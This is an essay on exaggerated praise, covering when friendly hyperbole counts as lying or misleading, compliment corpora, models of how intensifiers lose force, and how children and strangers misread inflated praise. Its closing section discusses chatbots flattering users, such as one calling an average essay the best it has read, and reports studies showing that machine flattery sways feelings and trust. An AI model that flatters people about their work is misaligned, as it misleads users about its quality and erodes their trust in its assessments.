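A harder case is a friend who would give the essay 6 and who calls nearly everything the best ever. She expects the writer to allow for this and conclude that she means 6, but he thinks she means 8. On Viebahn's definition she doesn't lie, because she never intended to communicate 8. A liar could also claim to have expected a bigger discount, but there can be evidence of what a speaker expected at the time. In the friend's case, this includes whether she really talks like this about everything, whether the writer has heard her do it, and what she did when he announced that he was submitting the essay. If she realised that he had taken her to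 mean 8 and kept quiet, she can no longer blame his false belief on bad luck, even though she told him no new lie.

Sometimes a friend expects the listener to discount her praise heavily. Suppose the writer is convinced that his essay is a 1, while Ruth thinks it deserves a 3. She knows that he will hardly believe her, so she says "best" in the hope of moving him up to 3. She is using Seneca's method of arriving at the truth by falsehood, and isn't trying to give him a false belief.

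It would be different if she agreed that the essay was a 1 and only wanted to make him less sure of it. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls this kind of remark a knowledge-lie. In an example in *Lying and Certainty*, Pietro is about to post a winning lottery ticket, and Luca tells him the wrong address. Luca doesn't expect Pietro to believe him, but wants him to go and check so that Luca can steal the ticket in the meantime. Marsili thinks Luca still intends to deceive, because he is trying to weaken a true belief. By the same reasoning, a friend can deceive the writer about a hopeless essay even if she never expects him to think it is good.

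### "I was obviously exaggerating"

This is a fair defence for Maya. It doesn't help Ruth, because exaggeration only explains the drop from 10 to 8.

Helen means the ranking literally and believes it is false. She lies even on Stokke's definition, which doesn't count Ruth as a liar, because she proposes that the writer accept exactly what she says. If he follows the group's habit and takes her to mean 8, her lie doesn't deceive him, and he arrives at her real opinion by accident.

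On Viebahn's definition, Helen lies only if she also commits herself to the ranking. She does so if she and the writer are discussing the competition, because he then has reason to take "best" strictly. But suppose she says it out of the blue, knowing that he is gullible and that anyone else in the group would take her to mean 8. She could later tell him, "You know how we all talk. I never claimed that it was literally the best." Viebahn thinks that commitment requires an intention to commit oneself, but his test also depends on which replies are consistent, and hers seems to be. If so, she has tried to mislead him without lying. The doctor who saw the son yesterday can appeal to the literal meaning of her words, whereas Helen appeals to the fact that her friends don't usually mean these words literally.

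Her reply may be consistent without being fair. Kreider (2022), in *Argumentative Hyperbole as Fallacy*, suggests judging this by asking whether the exaggeration would still have persuaded anyone after a discount. He analyses arguments in which a speaker presents something as more serious than it is, adds that anything so serious calls for action, and concludes that people should act. Helen's version is that the essay is a 10, a 10 belongs in the competition, and so he should enter. If he scales the 10 down to 8, her second step no longer applies to his essay.

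One of Kreider's examples is Donald Trump's defence of using emergency powers to fund a border wall, in which he described an "invasion" of drugs, gangs and people. In reply to the possible objection that listeners knew this was not literally an invasion, Kreider argues that even a strong description would not have justified emergency powers if it fell short of an invasion, so Trump's argument only works if listeners don't correct the exaggeration.

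Kreider finds the same fault in Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's talk of the world ending because of inaction on climate change. When critics objected, she said she had been using dark humour and sarcasm. Kreider doesn't doubt that she knew she was exaggerating. He argues that a milder, accurate statement would not have conveyed the urgency she wanted people to feel. This is his interpretation of her purpose. A listener who took her to mean "very serious harm" might still have thought it a good reason to act.

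Others have defended exaggeration in argument. Robert Fogelin held that speakers intend listeners to correct hyperbole to something less extreme but still strong. Francisca Snoeck Henkemans grants that hyperbole can make an argument more forceful, but denies that this is a fallacy, because the speaker isn't making a literal claim. Kreider finds it remarkable that an exaggeration could strengthen an argument if nobody is supposed to take it literally. Praise can do so because a writer who discounts "best" still learns that his friend enjoyed the essay and thinks it is about an 8, which is a better reason to enter than "It's fine."

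Whether the defence is fair therefore depends partly on the competition. If an 8 has a reasonable chance, Maya can call the essay the best she has read and urge him to enter, because her praise supports that advice even after he discounts it. If only a 10 is worth the entry fee, Helen can't use the ranking to persuade him and then say that he should have ignored it. Her motive matters too. Viebahn mentions a version of the doctor's story in which the speaker deceives the dying woman to inherit her fortune, and Saul doubts that people would think misleading her was better than lying to her in that case. If Helen keeps the entry fees, the writer is unlikely to care whether she lied to him or misled him.

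A friend may also be wrong about whether she was exaggerating. Kreider points out that some people sincerely believe their overstatements, and may later claim to have known better to avoid embarrassment. A friend who has just finished a moving essay may really think it the best she has read, and change her mind by morning. Her praise was a mistake rather than a lie, but it would be false for her to say later that she was obviously exaggerating. It would be more honest to say that she got carried away.

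### Misleading with a sincere opinion

An exaggeration can be sincere after the discount and still mislead. In another version of the story about Viebahn's gardener, Ada has a meagre crop but is really happy with it because she had thought all her plants were dead. She tells Bill, "I'm ecstatic about my crop of tomatoes." He scales "ecstatic" down to "really happy", which is true, but he also concludes that she has plenty of tomatoes. If she wants him to think so, she is misleading him without lying, because she only implies that the crop is large (an additive implicature).

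A friend who expected the essay to be a 1 could do the same. She finds that it is a 4 and says, "I'm over the moon about this!" The writer may see that she is very pleased and wrongly conclude that she thinks the essay is an 8. A larger discount wouldn't correct his mistake, because he misjudged the reason for her pleasure, not its strength. She couldn't defend "This is the best essay I've read" in the same way, because that sentence is about the essay, not her relief.

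Amy's praise at the gallery is accurate without a discount. She might rate the composition and the brushwork 9 each but the paintings as a whole 3, so she can mislead the painter by praising only the first two. Kreider's list of exaggerations includes a similar case, in which a speaker makes only true claims but leaves out facts that would make them less impressive.

Leaving things out can also convey criticism. Grice imagined a reference for a philosophy student that praises only his excellent English and regular attendance, and readers conclude that he is no good at philosophy. Amy has given the painter her opinion gently if she expects him to notice what she left out, but she is misleading him if she is relying on him to hear only the compliments.

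## What makes exaggeration acceptable between friends

Maya can call a friend's essay the best she has read without misleading him, because he knows roughly how much to discount her praise. Friends exaggerate their approval of one another so often that each expects it of the other, and Maya and her friend both rely on this convention.

### Why friends exaggerate their approval

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built their theory of politeness around *face*, the public image that people want others to respect. People like others to admire what they do and own, and Brown and Levinson list exaggerated interest, approval and sympathy among the ways to satisfy this wish. Nemesi quotes their example, "What a fantastic garden you have!"

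Nemesi also describes two principles from the linguist Geoffrey Leech. The Approbation Maxim is to favour praising other people, as in "What a marvellous meal you cooked!", and the Interest Principle is to say what is unpredictable and therefore interesting. Both can lead a friend to say "best" when she would have to say "very good" to follow Grice's rule about truth. But someone who only wants to be interesting will exaggerate how bad a film was just as freely.

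Nemesi studied dialogue from classic Hungarian films, because viewers know the characters' intentions, and concluded that people exaggerate to express emotion and to give a desired impression of themselves. The attitude they convey may be real or faked. A friend who raves about an essay may want to seem warm and generous. But film characters speak a scriptwriter's lines, so the films can't show how often real friends do this.

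These theories explain why people exaggerate their approval, but they don't show that the approval can be absent. Insincere praise pleases people only because they assume most praise is sincere. The gardener enjoys hearing that his garden is fantastic because he thinks his neighbour likes it, if perhaps less than she says. If he found out that she says the same to everyone on the street, he would conclude only that she is pleasant.

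Praise can also make people uncomfortable. Holmes (1986), in *Compliments and compliment responses in New Zealand English*, studied compliments both as friendly politeness and as possible threats to face. A writer told that his essay is the best a friend has read may feel he has to return the compliment, or may worry about living up to it next time.

### Stock compliments

People use only a few sentence patterns to praise one another. Manes and Wolfson (1981), in *The compliment formula*, analysed 686 compliments that observers had collected in everyday American life. Nine patterns covered 97.2% of them, and three covered 85%. Holmes (1988), in *Paying compliments*, reported the same result for the three most common patterns in 484 compliment exchanges in New Zealand.

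In *Fishing for compliments*, Jucker, Schneider and colleagues searched for the nine patterns in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of British speech and writing. They estimated that their searches found 343 compliments.

| Pattern | Example | Manes and Wolfson | British National Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is or looks nice | "Your hair looks nice" | 53.6% | 76.4% |
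| I like or love something | "I love your hair" | 16.1% | 3.2% |
| That is a nice something | "That is a nice piece of work" | 14.9% | 2.3% |
| The other six patterns | "You did a good job" | 12.6% | 18.1% |

The two columns count slightly different things. A broad search for the first pattern returned 114,252 phrases, too many to read, so Jucker and colleagues looked only for phrases with a word such as "really" or "very" in them. They also had trouble deciding what a compliment was. Two of them sorted the phrases separately and agreed on only about three quarters of those that at least one of them had accepted. One difficult phrase was "You're very kind", which a character says while laughing off a voodoo practitioner's offer of help, so it hardly matters whether he thinks the man is kind.

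"This is the best essay I've read" has the same structure as "That is a nice piece of work", but "best" is an unusual word in such a compliment. According to *A Cross-Cultural Study of Compliments and Compliment Responses in Conversation*, the five most common adjectives in the American compliments were "nice", "good", "beautiful", "pretty" and "great". New Zealanders preferred "lovely" to "pretty". All of these are milder than "best", so the essay's writer can notice that a friend who says "best" has chosen a stronger word than usual.

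A predictable sentence can also be informative. Railway announcers use the same few sentences all day, and passengers still learn when their trains are leaving. The research on compliments shows that people choose from a small stock of wordings, but not whether they would use those wordings for things they dislike.

The research has also dealt almost entirely with explicit compliments, as Boyle points out in *'You've worked with Elizabeth Taylor!'*. A friend who reads an essay and asks "Can I show this to my sister?" has praised it without using any of the nine patterns, and the writer may well value this more than an explicit compliment.

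### What listeners do with an exaggeration

Cano Mora (2003), in *At the Risk of Exaggerating*, examined nine informal conversations from the British National Corpus, mostly between friends or relatives, and found 88 exaggerations in 10,158 words, or about one every 115 words. Cano Mora (2008), in *Do We Ever Make a Molehill Out of a Mountain?*, counted 343 in 52,208 words from a wider range of settings, including business and teaching. Four fifths of these made something seem bigger or more extreme, and the rest made it seem smaller.

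The nine informal conversations contained 59 responses that showed understanding. In 22, the listener just said something like "yeah" or "mm". In the other 37, the listener did something that fitted the exaggeration, such as laughing, making a literal comment, or exaggerating in turn. For example, when Craig jokes that a woman called Vicky has a beard, Claire replies that she has one herself.

Cano Mora classed another 38 responses as negative. In 23 of these, the listener ignored the exaggeration or changed the subject, but may still have understood it. In nine, the listener asked the speaker to clarify, confirm or repeat it. In the other six, the listener missed, denied or corrected it. Stuart, for instance, seems to say that he has done all the washing-up, and Ann replies, "Most of them. There's only yours." Cano Mora attributes six of the fifteen cases in the last two groups to mishearing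 or to listeners who only pretended not to understand.

These figures suggest that exaggeration rarely causes confusion between people who know each other, but they may make it look safer than it is. Michael McCarthy and Ronald Carter, whose work Cano Mora draws on, suggest several signs by which researchers can recognise an exaggeration in a transcript, including that nobody challenges a plainly false statement and that the listener joins in. Researchers who rely on these signs will tend to miss exaggerations that listeners believed.

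One of Cano Mora's examples resembles the case of the essay. Nick tells Gavin, in coarse terms, that a film was terrible. Gavin asks whether it really was, then laughs and says he is glad he didn't watch it. Nick then asks him to imagine the worst American teen movie he has ever seen, and says this was it. Gavin almost certainly doesn't rank the film last because of this, but he does believe it was bad, so exaggerated verdicts between friends can evidently influence what they think.

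Speakers usually expect an enthusiastic reply to an exaggeration. The English Language Toolkit's *Intensification in conversation* summarises a study of American phone calls by the linguist Richard Ogden, who looked at words that speakers stretch out or say more loudly for effect. The expected reply is something like "wow". In one call, a speaker says that somebody who eats a great deal is "SO SKINNY", and the listener answers only "mhm". The listener says "wow" only after the speaker describes how much cereal he eats between meals and adds that the household gets through a box every two days.

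A writer can't easily say "wow" about his own essay without sounding vain, so he is more likely to say something modest, which may invite further exaggeration. The sociologist Anita Pomerantz observed that people use extreme wording, such as "everyone" or "the best", to defend a claim against doubt. If he says "It's a bit of a mess, really", his friend might naturally reply "No, it's the best essay I've read", mainly to overcome his objection. But if he just says "mhm" and waits, she may supply some evidence, as the speaker in the phone call did. He will learn more from hearing which paragraph she liked than from a second superlative.

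### Whether a formula asserts anything

Someone might defend even Ruth, who thinks the essay is poor, by saying that praise between friends is a formula that asserts nothing. Some polite phrases do work like this. People used to sign letters "your humble servant" without claiming to be servants.

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant poses what he calls casuistical questions, which are short puzzles about particular duties. One is whether it is a lie to end a letter with "your obedient servant", and he notes that this deceives nobody. He then considers an author who asks a reader, "How do you like my work?" The reader could avoid answering by making a joke, but few people have one ready. *Kant's Casuistical Questions* (Ramsauer, 2026) quotes the passage in translation: "The author will take the slightest hesitation in answering as an insult." Kant asks whether the reader may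 then say what the author expects to hear, but he doesn't answer.

A contributor to the website AskPhilosophers thinks Kant's silence is significant, because Kant would surely have said so if he had been convinced that the reader must not lie to or mislead the author. This is weak evidence, since Kant leaves many of his other casuistical questions open too, and this one follows a discussion that condemns lying as a violation of one's duty to oneself. The contributor also notes that Kant is asking only about untruths told solely out of politeness. A reader who hopes to gain something from the author can't use that excuse.

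William Paley, an English clergyman and philosopher, explained in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785) why polite phrases at the end of a letter aren't lies. He considered a lie a breach of promise, because anyone who speaks seriously to someone else tacitly promises to tell the truth. Nobody takes the end of a letter as such a promise or relies on it, so the writer breaks no promise. However, Paley also held that people deceive when their words aren't true in the sense they expect the listener to understand, and by this standard Maya is honest and Ruth isn't.

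Paley's explanation suggests testing whether a phrase is an empty formula by asking whether anyone would be entitled to rely on it. Someone who receives a letter signed "your humble servant" would be wrong to expect the sender to work for him. But a writer whose friend calls his essay the best she has read can reasonably ask whether he should submit it, so by this test the praise is not an empty formula.

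To count as a formula, a phrase must also be one people use whatever they think. Recipients knew that a man could sign himself "your humble servant" to someone he despised. Suppose three in ten of the essays a friend reads are good, and she says "best" about 90% of the good ones. How much the writer can learn from the word depends on how often she says it about the others.

| How often she says "best" about the other essays | Chance that his essay is good if she says "best" | Chance that it is good if she doesn't |
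|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Her praise works like the sign-off in a letter only in the last row, because the writer's estimate stays at 0.30 whatever she says. In the middle row, her praise raises his estimate a little and her silence lowers it a lot.

This affects Kant's example too. If the author takes hesitation as a sign that the reader dislikes the book, he must think that readers who like it hesitate less often. Prompt praise is then at least slight evidence that the reader likes it, so it isn't empty. The defence could still work if hesitation were merely bad manners, like leaving out the closing phrase of a letter. But an author who asks what someone thinks of his work is usually bothered by what the hesitation reveals, not just by the rudeness.

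Between friends, "the best essay I've read" is partly a set phrase. Friends may say it without comparing the essay to others, but few say it without considering whether they liked the essay. If a group said it about every essay, it would become purely a set phrase, and members would need another way to tell one another that an essay was good.

### What the convention depends on

Whether a writer can be expected to discount a friend's praise depends mainly on how well he knows her habits, what history they share, whether they praise each other's work, how much is at stake, and whether he has asked her to judge his work. These conditions follow from how the convention of exaggerated praise works, but nobody seems to have tested them separately.

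It matters most that the listener knows the speaker's habits, since a "best" that she says every week means less than one she says once in ten years. The speaker also has to know that he knows them, or she may mislead him, as Maya misled the newcomer to her group.

Shared history teaches a student how his friend tends to praise and lets him check her praise against results. If she called his last essay brilliant and it failed, he can judge how much "brilliant" means when she says it again. She also has a reason to be careful, since she will still know him when his current essay is marked. A listener outside the friendship can't rely on either the history or her reason to be careful.

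Friends usually take turns praising each other. If a writer called his friend's last essay the best he had ever read, and meant that he quite liked it, he has a good idea of what she means when she says the same about his. But trading praise can also corrupt it. If she praises him so that he will praise her next week, she is no longer exaggerating solely out of politeness.

Misjudging an exaggeration does little harm when the stakes are low. If Gavin scales Nick's opinion down too little, he misses a film he might have enjoyed. If a writer scales a friend's praise down too little, he may pay to enter a competition he can't win, or stop revising an essay that his degree depends on. The stakes can also rise after the friend has spoken. She may say "best" over coffee, when nothing depends on it, and he may remember it a month later when he is deciding whether to apply for a writing course.

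Asking for an opinion changes what a friend is entitled to expect, but people who ask don't always want a verdict. In one of the exchanges that Jucker and colleagues collected, Dolly remarks that her blouse and skirt don't look too bad, and asks, "d'you think?" The reply is "You look very nice, Dolly." She was fishing for a compliment and got one. A writer who says "It's all right, isn't it?" the night after handing in his essay may want the same. If he says it the night before, when he can still change something, his friend should assume he wants her opinion. If she can't tell, she can ask him which he wants.

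These conditions can make up for one another. A sister who has heard a writer's friends praise him for twenty years could tell fairly accurately what one of them means by "best", even with a lot at stake. If the listener doesn't have that knowledge, the friend has to be more literal as the stakes rise.

### How exaggeration wears out

How much a listener should discount exaggerated praise may change from one year to the next, because words lose their force as people overuse them. *The adverb-ly adjective construction in English* describes a kind of inflation among intensifiers, words like "very" that strengthen an adjective. Once an intensifier becomes very common, people start to use others instead. "Very" was once the most common in English, but "really" has overtaken it.

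In *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*, Krieger (2023) attributes this inflation to a conflict between speakers and listeners. A diner who says it took a million years to get a table is using honest hyperbole, because she wants her listener to know how she really feels. Dishonest hyperbole is emphasis meant to get a stronger response, whether or not it matches the facts. Krieger puts intensifiers in this second group, citing a child who tells a parent "I am so very hungry." That classification is too sweeping, since some children who say this are very hungry. The distinction still fits praise well, because Maya's praise is honest hyperbole and Ruth's is dishonest.

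Krieger models the conflict as a game. A speaker sees how things are, on a scale where the only values are 0, 1/2 and 1, and says one of three words. The listener doesn't see the value, and responds to the word with 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. For an essay, the value would be its quality and the response would be how good the writer thinks it is. The listener does best if the response equals the true value. The speaker may do best if it is higher, and both do worse the further the response is from the one they want. Krieger measures the conflict as:

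Γ = 12 × Σ p(s) · γ(s)

Here *s* is the true value, p(s) is how often it occurs, and γ(s) is how far above *s* the speaker wants the response to be. The sum runs over the three equally common values, and multiplying by 12 makes the result a whole number. If a speaker wants a response that is 1/4 too high when the value is 0 or 1/2, and an accurate one when it is 1, then Γ = 12 × (1/12 + 1/12 + 0) = 2.

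Krieger simulated a hundred speakers and a hundred listeners over thousands of generations. Players who did well left more offspring, who learned their parents' use of words imperfectly and occasionally started with a random use. Everyone began with one word for each of three values. When Γ was below 2, most speakers kept all three words. When it was between 2 and 4, they tended to use two, and above 4 they tended to use one for everything, so listeners learned nothing from it. Speakers had started to use the strong words for weaker cases, and listeners had learned to respond less to those words.

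As a simpler example, suppose that a group of friends write essays that are equally likely to deserve 4, 6 or 8 out of 10, and that they start by calling these "decent", "good" and "brilliant". Out of kindness, each friend wants the writer to think his essay is 2 points better than she thinks it is, so she picks the word that will bring him closest to that. After each round, the writers take each word to mean the average score of the essays their friends have just used it for. In the third round, somebody starts saying "the best essay I've read", which the writers at first take to mean 8.

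| Round | What "good" means | What "brilliant" means | What "best" means | Friends call a 4 | Friends call a 6 | Friends call an 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | Not in use | Good | Brilliant | Brilliant |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | Not in use | Brilliant | Brilliant | Brilliant |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Brilliant | Best | Best |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | Best | Best | Best |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | Best | Best | Best |

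In the first round, friends say "brilliant" about essays worth 6 and 8, so writers learn to take it as 7. By the third round, it means 6, the score of an average essay. Switching to "best" makes their praise somewhat stronger at first, but that word weakens too. By the fifth round, friends say "best" about every essay, and they will need a stronger phrase, such as "the best essay anyone has ever written", to convey that an essay is better than average.

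In this example, kindness to weak writers hurts strong ones. In the fifth round, the writer of a 4 thinks his essay is worth 6, as his friend wanted, but so does the writer of an 8. Krieger makes a similar point about job applicants, where strong candidates would prefer everyone to be honest and weak ones benefit from exaggeration. If the friends had wanted writers to have accurate opinions of their essays, they would have kept using the words they started with.

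Returning favours doesn't prevent this. Krieger also ran a version in which every player took both roles, and the results were almost the same. Friends who praise each other may understand one another's exaggerations perfectly and still weaken the words through overuse.

In another version, Krieger added a new word every 500 generations and assumed that listeners would at first interpret it as strongly as possible. When players rarely changed their habits, most still used only two words. When they changed more often, speakers who used every word did as well as those who used only two, because some listeners still responded strongly to the old words.

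Krieger compares the model with several kinds of evidence about real intensifiers, including claims in eight British news outlets, over about twenty years, that football players had given more than 100% effort. The figures 110, 120, 130 and 140 appeared in that order, each at about the time the previous one had become frequent, and the older figures remained in use. This pattern looks much like that of the friends who move from "brilliant" to "best". The football figures are less clearly dishonest hyperbole. Nobody can give 110%, so a coach who says it may just be conveying his enthusiasm, and the figures could have risen because people got bored with the old ones.

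Krieger also compared the model with eight studies of intensifiers. The rate at which words changed places in frequency rank was 0.002 to 0.051 in the studies and 0 to 0.01 in the model, so the highest real rate was about five times the model's highest. Teenagers' speech had the highest rate, and written texts had very low ones. Krieger thinks listeners respond most strongly to novel words, which would help explain the difference, because the model doesn't include novelty. The simulations show that a conflict between speakers and listeners is enough to wear words out, but not how much of the wear in real conversation it causes.

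Words can also regain their force. Krieger describes a survey in Toronto in which younger people had made "really" their main intensifier, although an older group hardly used it. An intensifier that has become rare may surprise people again. Something similar may happen to "good" in a group where people call every essay the best they have read. If one member never does this, a writer has reason to be pleased when she tells him his essay is good.

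## When listeners take exaggerated praise at face value

To discount praise correctly, a listener has to realise that the speaker is exaggerating and know roughly by how much. Young children often don't realise it. Adults usually do, but they may misjudge how much to discount praise from a stranger, a foreigner or a chatbot.

### How children learn to hear exaggeration

Psychologists who study figurative language in children have worked mostly on irony, which, like exaggerated praise, is plainly untrue if taken literally. Summarizing earlier experiments, Nakassis and Snedeker (2002) report that young children lean towards literal interpretations and so tend to treat a blatantly false statement as a lie or a mistake. A five-year-old whose aunt says she has been waiting a million years for him may well correct her. Nakassis and Snedeker don't conclude that such children can't understand irony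 at all. Older children detect subtler irony and manage tests that demand more memory, so part of the younger ones' trouble may come from the tests.

Airenti (2016), in *Playing with Expectations*, disputes a view common in the research that young children think every statement is either true or a lie, and so would not distinguish hyperbole from lying. She objects that this view rests on tasks children fail, and she collected parents' reports of what children say at home. One six-year-old girl told her parents that they were old, then said she was kidding and that they were "the most beautiful parents in the world", and hugged them. After seeing her mother break two glasses, a three-year-old told her that she was really good at doing the dishes.

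These children seem to know that they aren't stating facts. But the stories come from parents, who tend to remember the funny ones. Airenti also acknowledges that a child who makes adults laugh may not have meant to.

Recordings of family life are better evidence. In *Children's understanding and production of verbal irony in family conversations*, Recchia, Howe and colleagues (2010) observed 39 families at home for six 90-minute sessions each. Each family had two children, aged about six and four on average. The children had begun to use irony, which in this study included hyperbole, and they used hyperbole and rhetorical questions most readily. When other people were being ironic, however, the children best understood sarcasm and rhetorical questions. A child may therefore exaggerate before she can reliably tell when somebody else is exaggerating.

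Understanding doesn't improve steadily with age either. The University of Oslo's *Why do children take things so literally?* reports a finding by the linguist Ingrid Lossius Falkum, whose team has tested more than 3,000 children. From about the age of four, children go through a literal phase that typically lasts several years. In one task, the researchers asked children to point to "the head with the spaghetti". The children chose a picture that fitted the words literally if there was one, and otherwise chose the one that fitted them as a metaphor.

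In another test, a researcher said that Peppa Pig was in the basement, meaning a book about her. Five- and six-year-olds took this to mean the pig herself, and explained that those were the words the researcher had used. Younger children did better. Falkum thinks older children notice that the words could have more than one meaning and choose the safest, especially when the speaker is an adult with some authority.

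The results from Falkum's team suggest how a five-year-old will interpret "This is the best drawing I've ever seen," although the study wasn't about praise. The sentence makes sense literally and comes from an adult, so he has no reason to look for another meaning and will probably believe that his drawing is the best.

Stronger wording may even make a young child surer that praise is sincere. In *"That's really clever!" Ironic hyperbole understanding in children*, Aguert, Le Vallois and colleagues (2017) showed 40 six-year-olds and 40 ten-year-olds cartoons in which characters criticised one another ironically, as when somebody does something stupid and hears "That's really clever!" Adults find irony easier to recognise when the speaker exaggerates, because the words then clash more obviously with the facts. Exaggeration helped the ten-year-olds in the same way, but the six-year-olds understood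 the irony less well with it. Aguert and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that young children attend either to the words or to the situation and don't compare them. A six-year-old can therefore take "really" as a reason to believe the compliment.

Understanding what a speaker means is also different from understanding why she said it. *Figurative language processing in atypical populations* describes a study in which the psychologists MacKay and Shaw tested autistic children and a comparison group on hyperbole and five other kinds of figurative speech, scoring the two abilities separately. Both groups found irony the hardest, particularly identifying the speaker's purpose. A child might likewise understand that when his aunt calls his drawing "the best", she only means it is very good, but not that she said it because he had been crying.

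Adults can revert to literal interpretation too. Falkum's team recruited philosophers from the University of Oslo for studies of irony but had to stop because many of the philosophers interpreted the statements as literally as the children had. Falkum suspects that they approached the task too philosophically and perhaps thought someone was trying to deceive them.

### "Incredibly beautiful"

Adults often give children stronger praise than they have earned, usually with good intentions. In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) studied what they call inflated praise, which may differ from simple praise by a single word, as "You're incredibly good at this" differs from "You're good at this."

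According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Being Called "Incredibly Good" Is Bad for Children*, adults in one study gave twice as much inflated praise to children identified as having low self-esteem as to children with high self-esteem. The same tendency appeared in another study, which involved 114 parents, most of them mothers, interacting with their own children.

If the two groups of children are equally large, two thirds of all inflated praise goes to children with low self-esteem. The word "incredibly" is then evidence that the adult thinks the child needs cheering up, as well as that she likes what he has done. Kao and colleagues' model leaves out speakers who exaggerate out of kindness, but they seem to be common here.

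The third study was an experiment with 240 children. Pacific Standard's *For Kids With Low Self-Esteem, Excessive Praise Has Unintended Consequences* describes how it worked:

1. Each child copied Vincent van Gogh's painting *Wild Roses*, having heard that a famous painter would assess the result.
2. The painter, who didn't exist, appeared to study the drawing for a few minutes and then sent the child a note. Some notes contained no praise, some called the drawing "beautiful", and some called it "incredibly beautiful".
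3. The child chose what to copy next. The researchers warned that the difficult pictures might lead to many mistakes but would teach the child a lot.

*That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!* reports that children with low self-esteem were less likely to choose difficult pictures if a painter had called their drawing incredibly beautiful, while children with high self-esteem were more likely to.

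If the children had scaled "incredibly beautiful" down to "beautiful", the two notes would have had the same effect. The extra word changed what they did, so they hadn't discounted it completely, but the experiment doesn't show that they believed it. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that inflated praise conveys to children that they must keep meeting very high standards, which discourages those who doubt themselves. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, they acknowledge that they didn't measure the process behind the effect.

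A child who didn't believe the note could have behaved the same way. People interpret praise based on what they think the speaker expected of them, and *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that praise beyond those expectations can sound patronising or insincere. A boy who thinks he drew his roses badly might decide that the painter felt sorry for him, and pick an easy picture to avoid more pity. To distinguish this from fear of a high standard, the researchers would have had to ask each child how good he thought his drawing was, before and after he read the note.

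A later study followed Dutch children and observed them at home and at school. According to the National Elf Service, a website that appraises research, the more inflated praise parents gave at the start, the lower their child's self-esteem was at the end. The site considers it a strength that the study followed children over time, but notes that the group was small, that the researchers looked at praise in only a few situations, and that the results might differ in a country such as China. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because parents are more inclined to inflate their praise when a child already has low self-esteem.

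*The Praise Paradox* (Brummelman, Crocker and Bushman, 2016) reviews this research together with work on person praise, such as "You're smart!", which can also backfire with children who have low self-esteem. Earlier experiments had found that children seek more challenges and persist longer after praise for how they worked than after praise for what they are like, but Li and Bates (2019) didn't find this among students aged nine to thirteen in China. Their study didn't test inflated praise, so it isn't direct evidence against the drawing experiment. It is still a good reason not to assume that praise will affect children everywhere in the same way.

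### Praise from another culture

Henderlong and Lepper's (2002) review of research on praise lists culture among the things that determine how people interpret praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues, who rely on this review, cite studies reporting that cultures differ in how often and how intensely people praise, and in whether they praise effort or results.

Differences like these can mislead people in both directions. Suppose two groups score essays from 1 to 10 in the same way, and every score is equally common. The lavish group calls an essay "brilliant" if it scores 6 or more and "good" if it scores 4 or 5. The sparing group calls an essay "brilliant" only if it scores 9 or 10, and "good" if it scores 6 to 8.

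| Who is speaking | Average score of a "good" essay | Average score of a "brilliant" essay |
|---|---|---|
| Lavish group | 4.5 | 8 |
| Sparing group | 7 | 9.5 |

A writer from the sparing group who hears "brilliant" from a lavish friend will think she means 9.5 when she means 8. A writer from the lavish group who hears "good" from a sparing friend will think she means 4.5 when she means 7. The second mistake is larger, and it is harder to notice because people don't expect a plain word like "good" to mislead them. Neither friend has exaggerated by the standards of her own group, and neither has lied.

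Corpus research hasn't measured differences of this kind. The American and New Zealand studies of compliments both dealt with English, and the researchers counted wordings without asking listeners how favorable they thought the speaker's opinion was. Researchers could measure expectations first, as Kao and colleagues did for prices, by asking people in several countries how good an essay usually is when someone calls it brilliant.

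People reading in a second language may know the dictionary meaning of "incredible" but not that English speakers often use it for ordinary praise, and so take a routine compliment for astonishment. They may also make the opposite mistake if they have heard that English speakers gush, and dismiss a friend who really was astonished. The children Falkum studied preferred a literal meaning because they were anxious to use words correctly, and adult learners may do so for a similar reason. This is a guess, which a controlled test could check by showing native and second-language readers the same comments on the same essay and asking each reader what mark the commenter would give it.

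### Praise in writing from a stranger

The painter in the drawing experiment was a stranger who praised the children in writing. They couldn't hear whether he stressed "incredibly" or see whether he was smiling, and they didn't know what he usually said about children's drawings. Nakassis and Snedeker observe that irony ranges from subtle to crass, depending partly on how strong the clues to the speaker's intention are. Writing removes many of the same clues to exaggeration.

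Some of the cues that mark spoken praise as exaggerated have substitutes in writing. A friend who types "BEST. ESSAY. EVER." probably isn't ranking essays, and the writer can tell without hearing her voice. But nothing on the page can replace familiarity with a person's habits. An anonymous reader who comments under an online essay that it is the best he has read this year may say so every day, or may never have left a comment before. The writer could look through his other comments, but few people bother.

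Conversation also lets people correct a misunderstanding as it happens. Gavin, for instance, could ask Nick whether the film was really that bad. Someone who reads a comment can't always ask. A friend who saw him rush off to enter a competition could tell him she had been exaggerating, but a commenter doesn't see him do it.

Most often, the writer doesn't know how much to discount the praise. He can tell that "the best essay ever written" isn't literally true, but he can't tell whether a stranger who says it means a 9 or a 6 out of 10.

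### Praise from machines

People respond to praise from a machine even when they know that it is empty. *Silicon Sycophants*, a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass, found that people flattered by a computer felt better, and thought better of the computer, than people who got neutral feedback, although the flattered people knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had done. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite this experiment and *Machine talk*, by Chai, Li and Huang (2026), as evidence that such praise from computers and AI systems influences people's feelings, trust and evaluations.

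The finding doesn't show that users believe what chatbots say about their work, because someone can enjoy a compliment without learning anything from it. The gardener whose neighbour calls every garden fantastic may still be in a better mood after talking to her.

Suppose a writer rates his own essay 5 out of 10, and a chatbot then tells him it is the best essay it has read. Here are four ways he could react.

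| His own score afterwards | What he takes the praise to mean | Effect of the praise |
|---|---|---|
| 5, but he feels better | Nothing | It improved his mood and left his opinion alone |
| 7 | About 7 | He discounted it and believed the rest |
| 7 | Nothing | It changed his opinion although he had dismissed it |
| 10 | 10 | He took it at face value |

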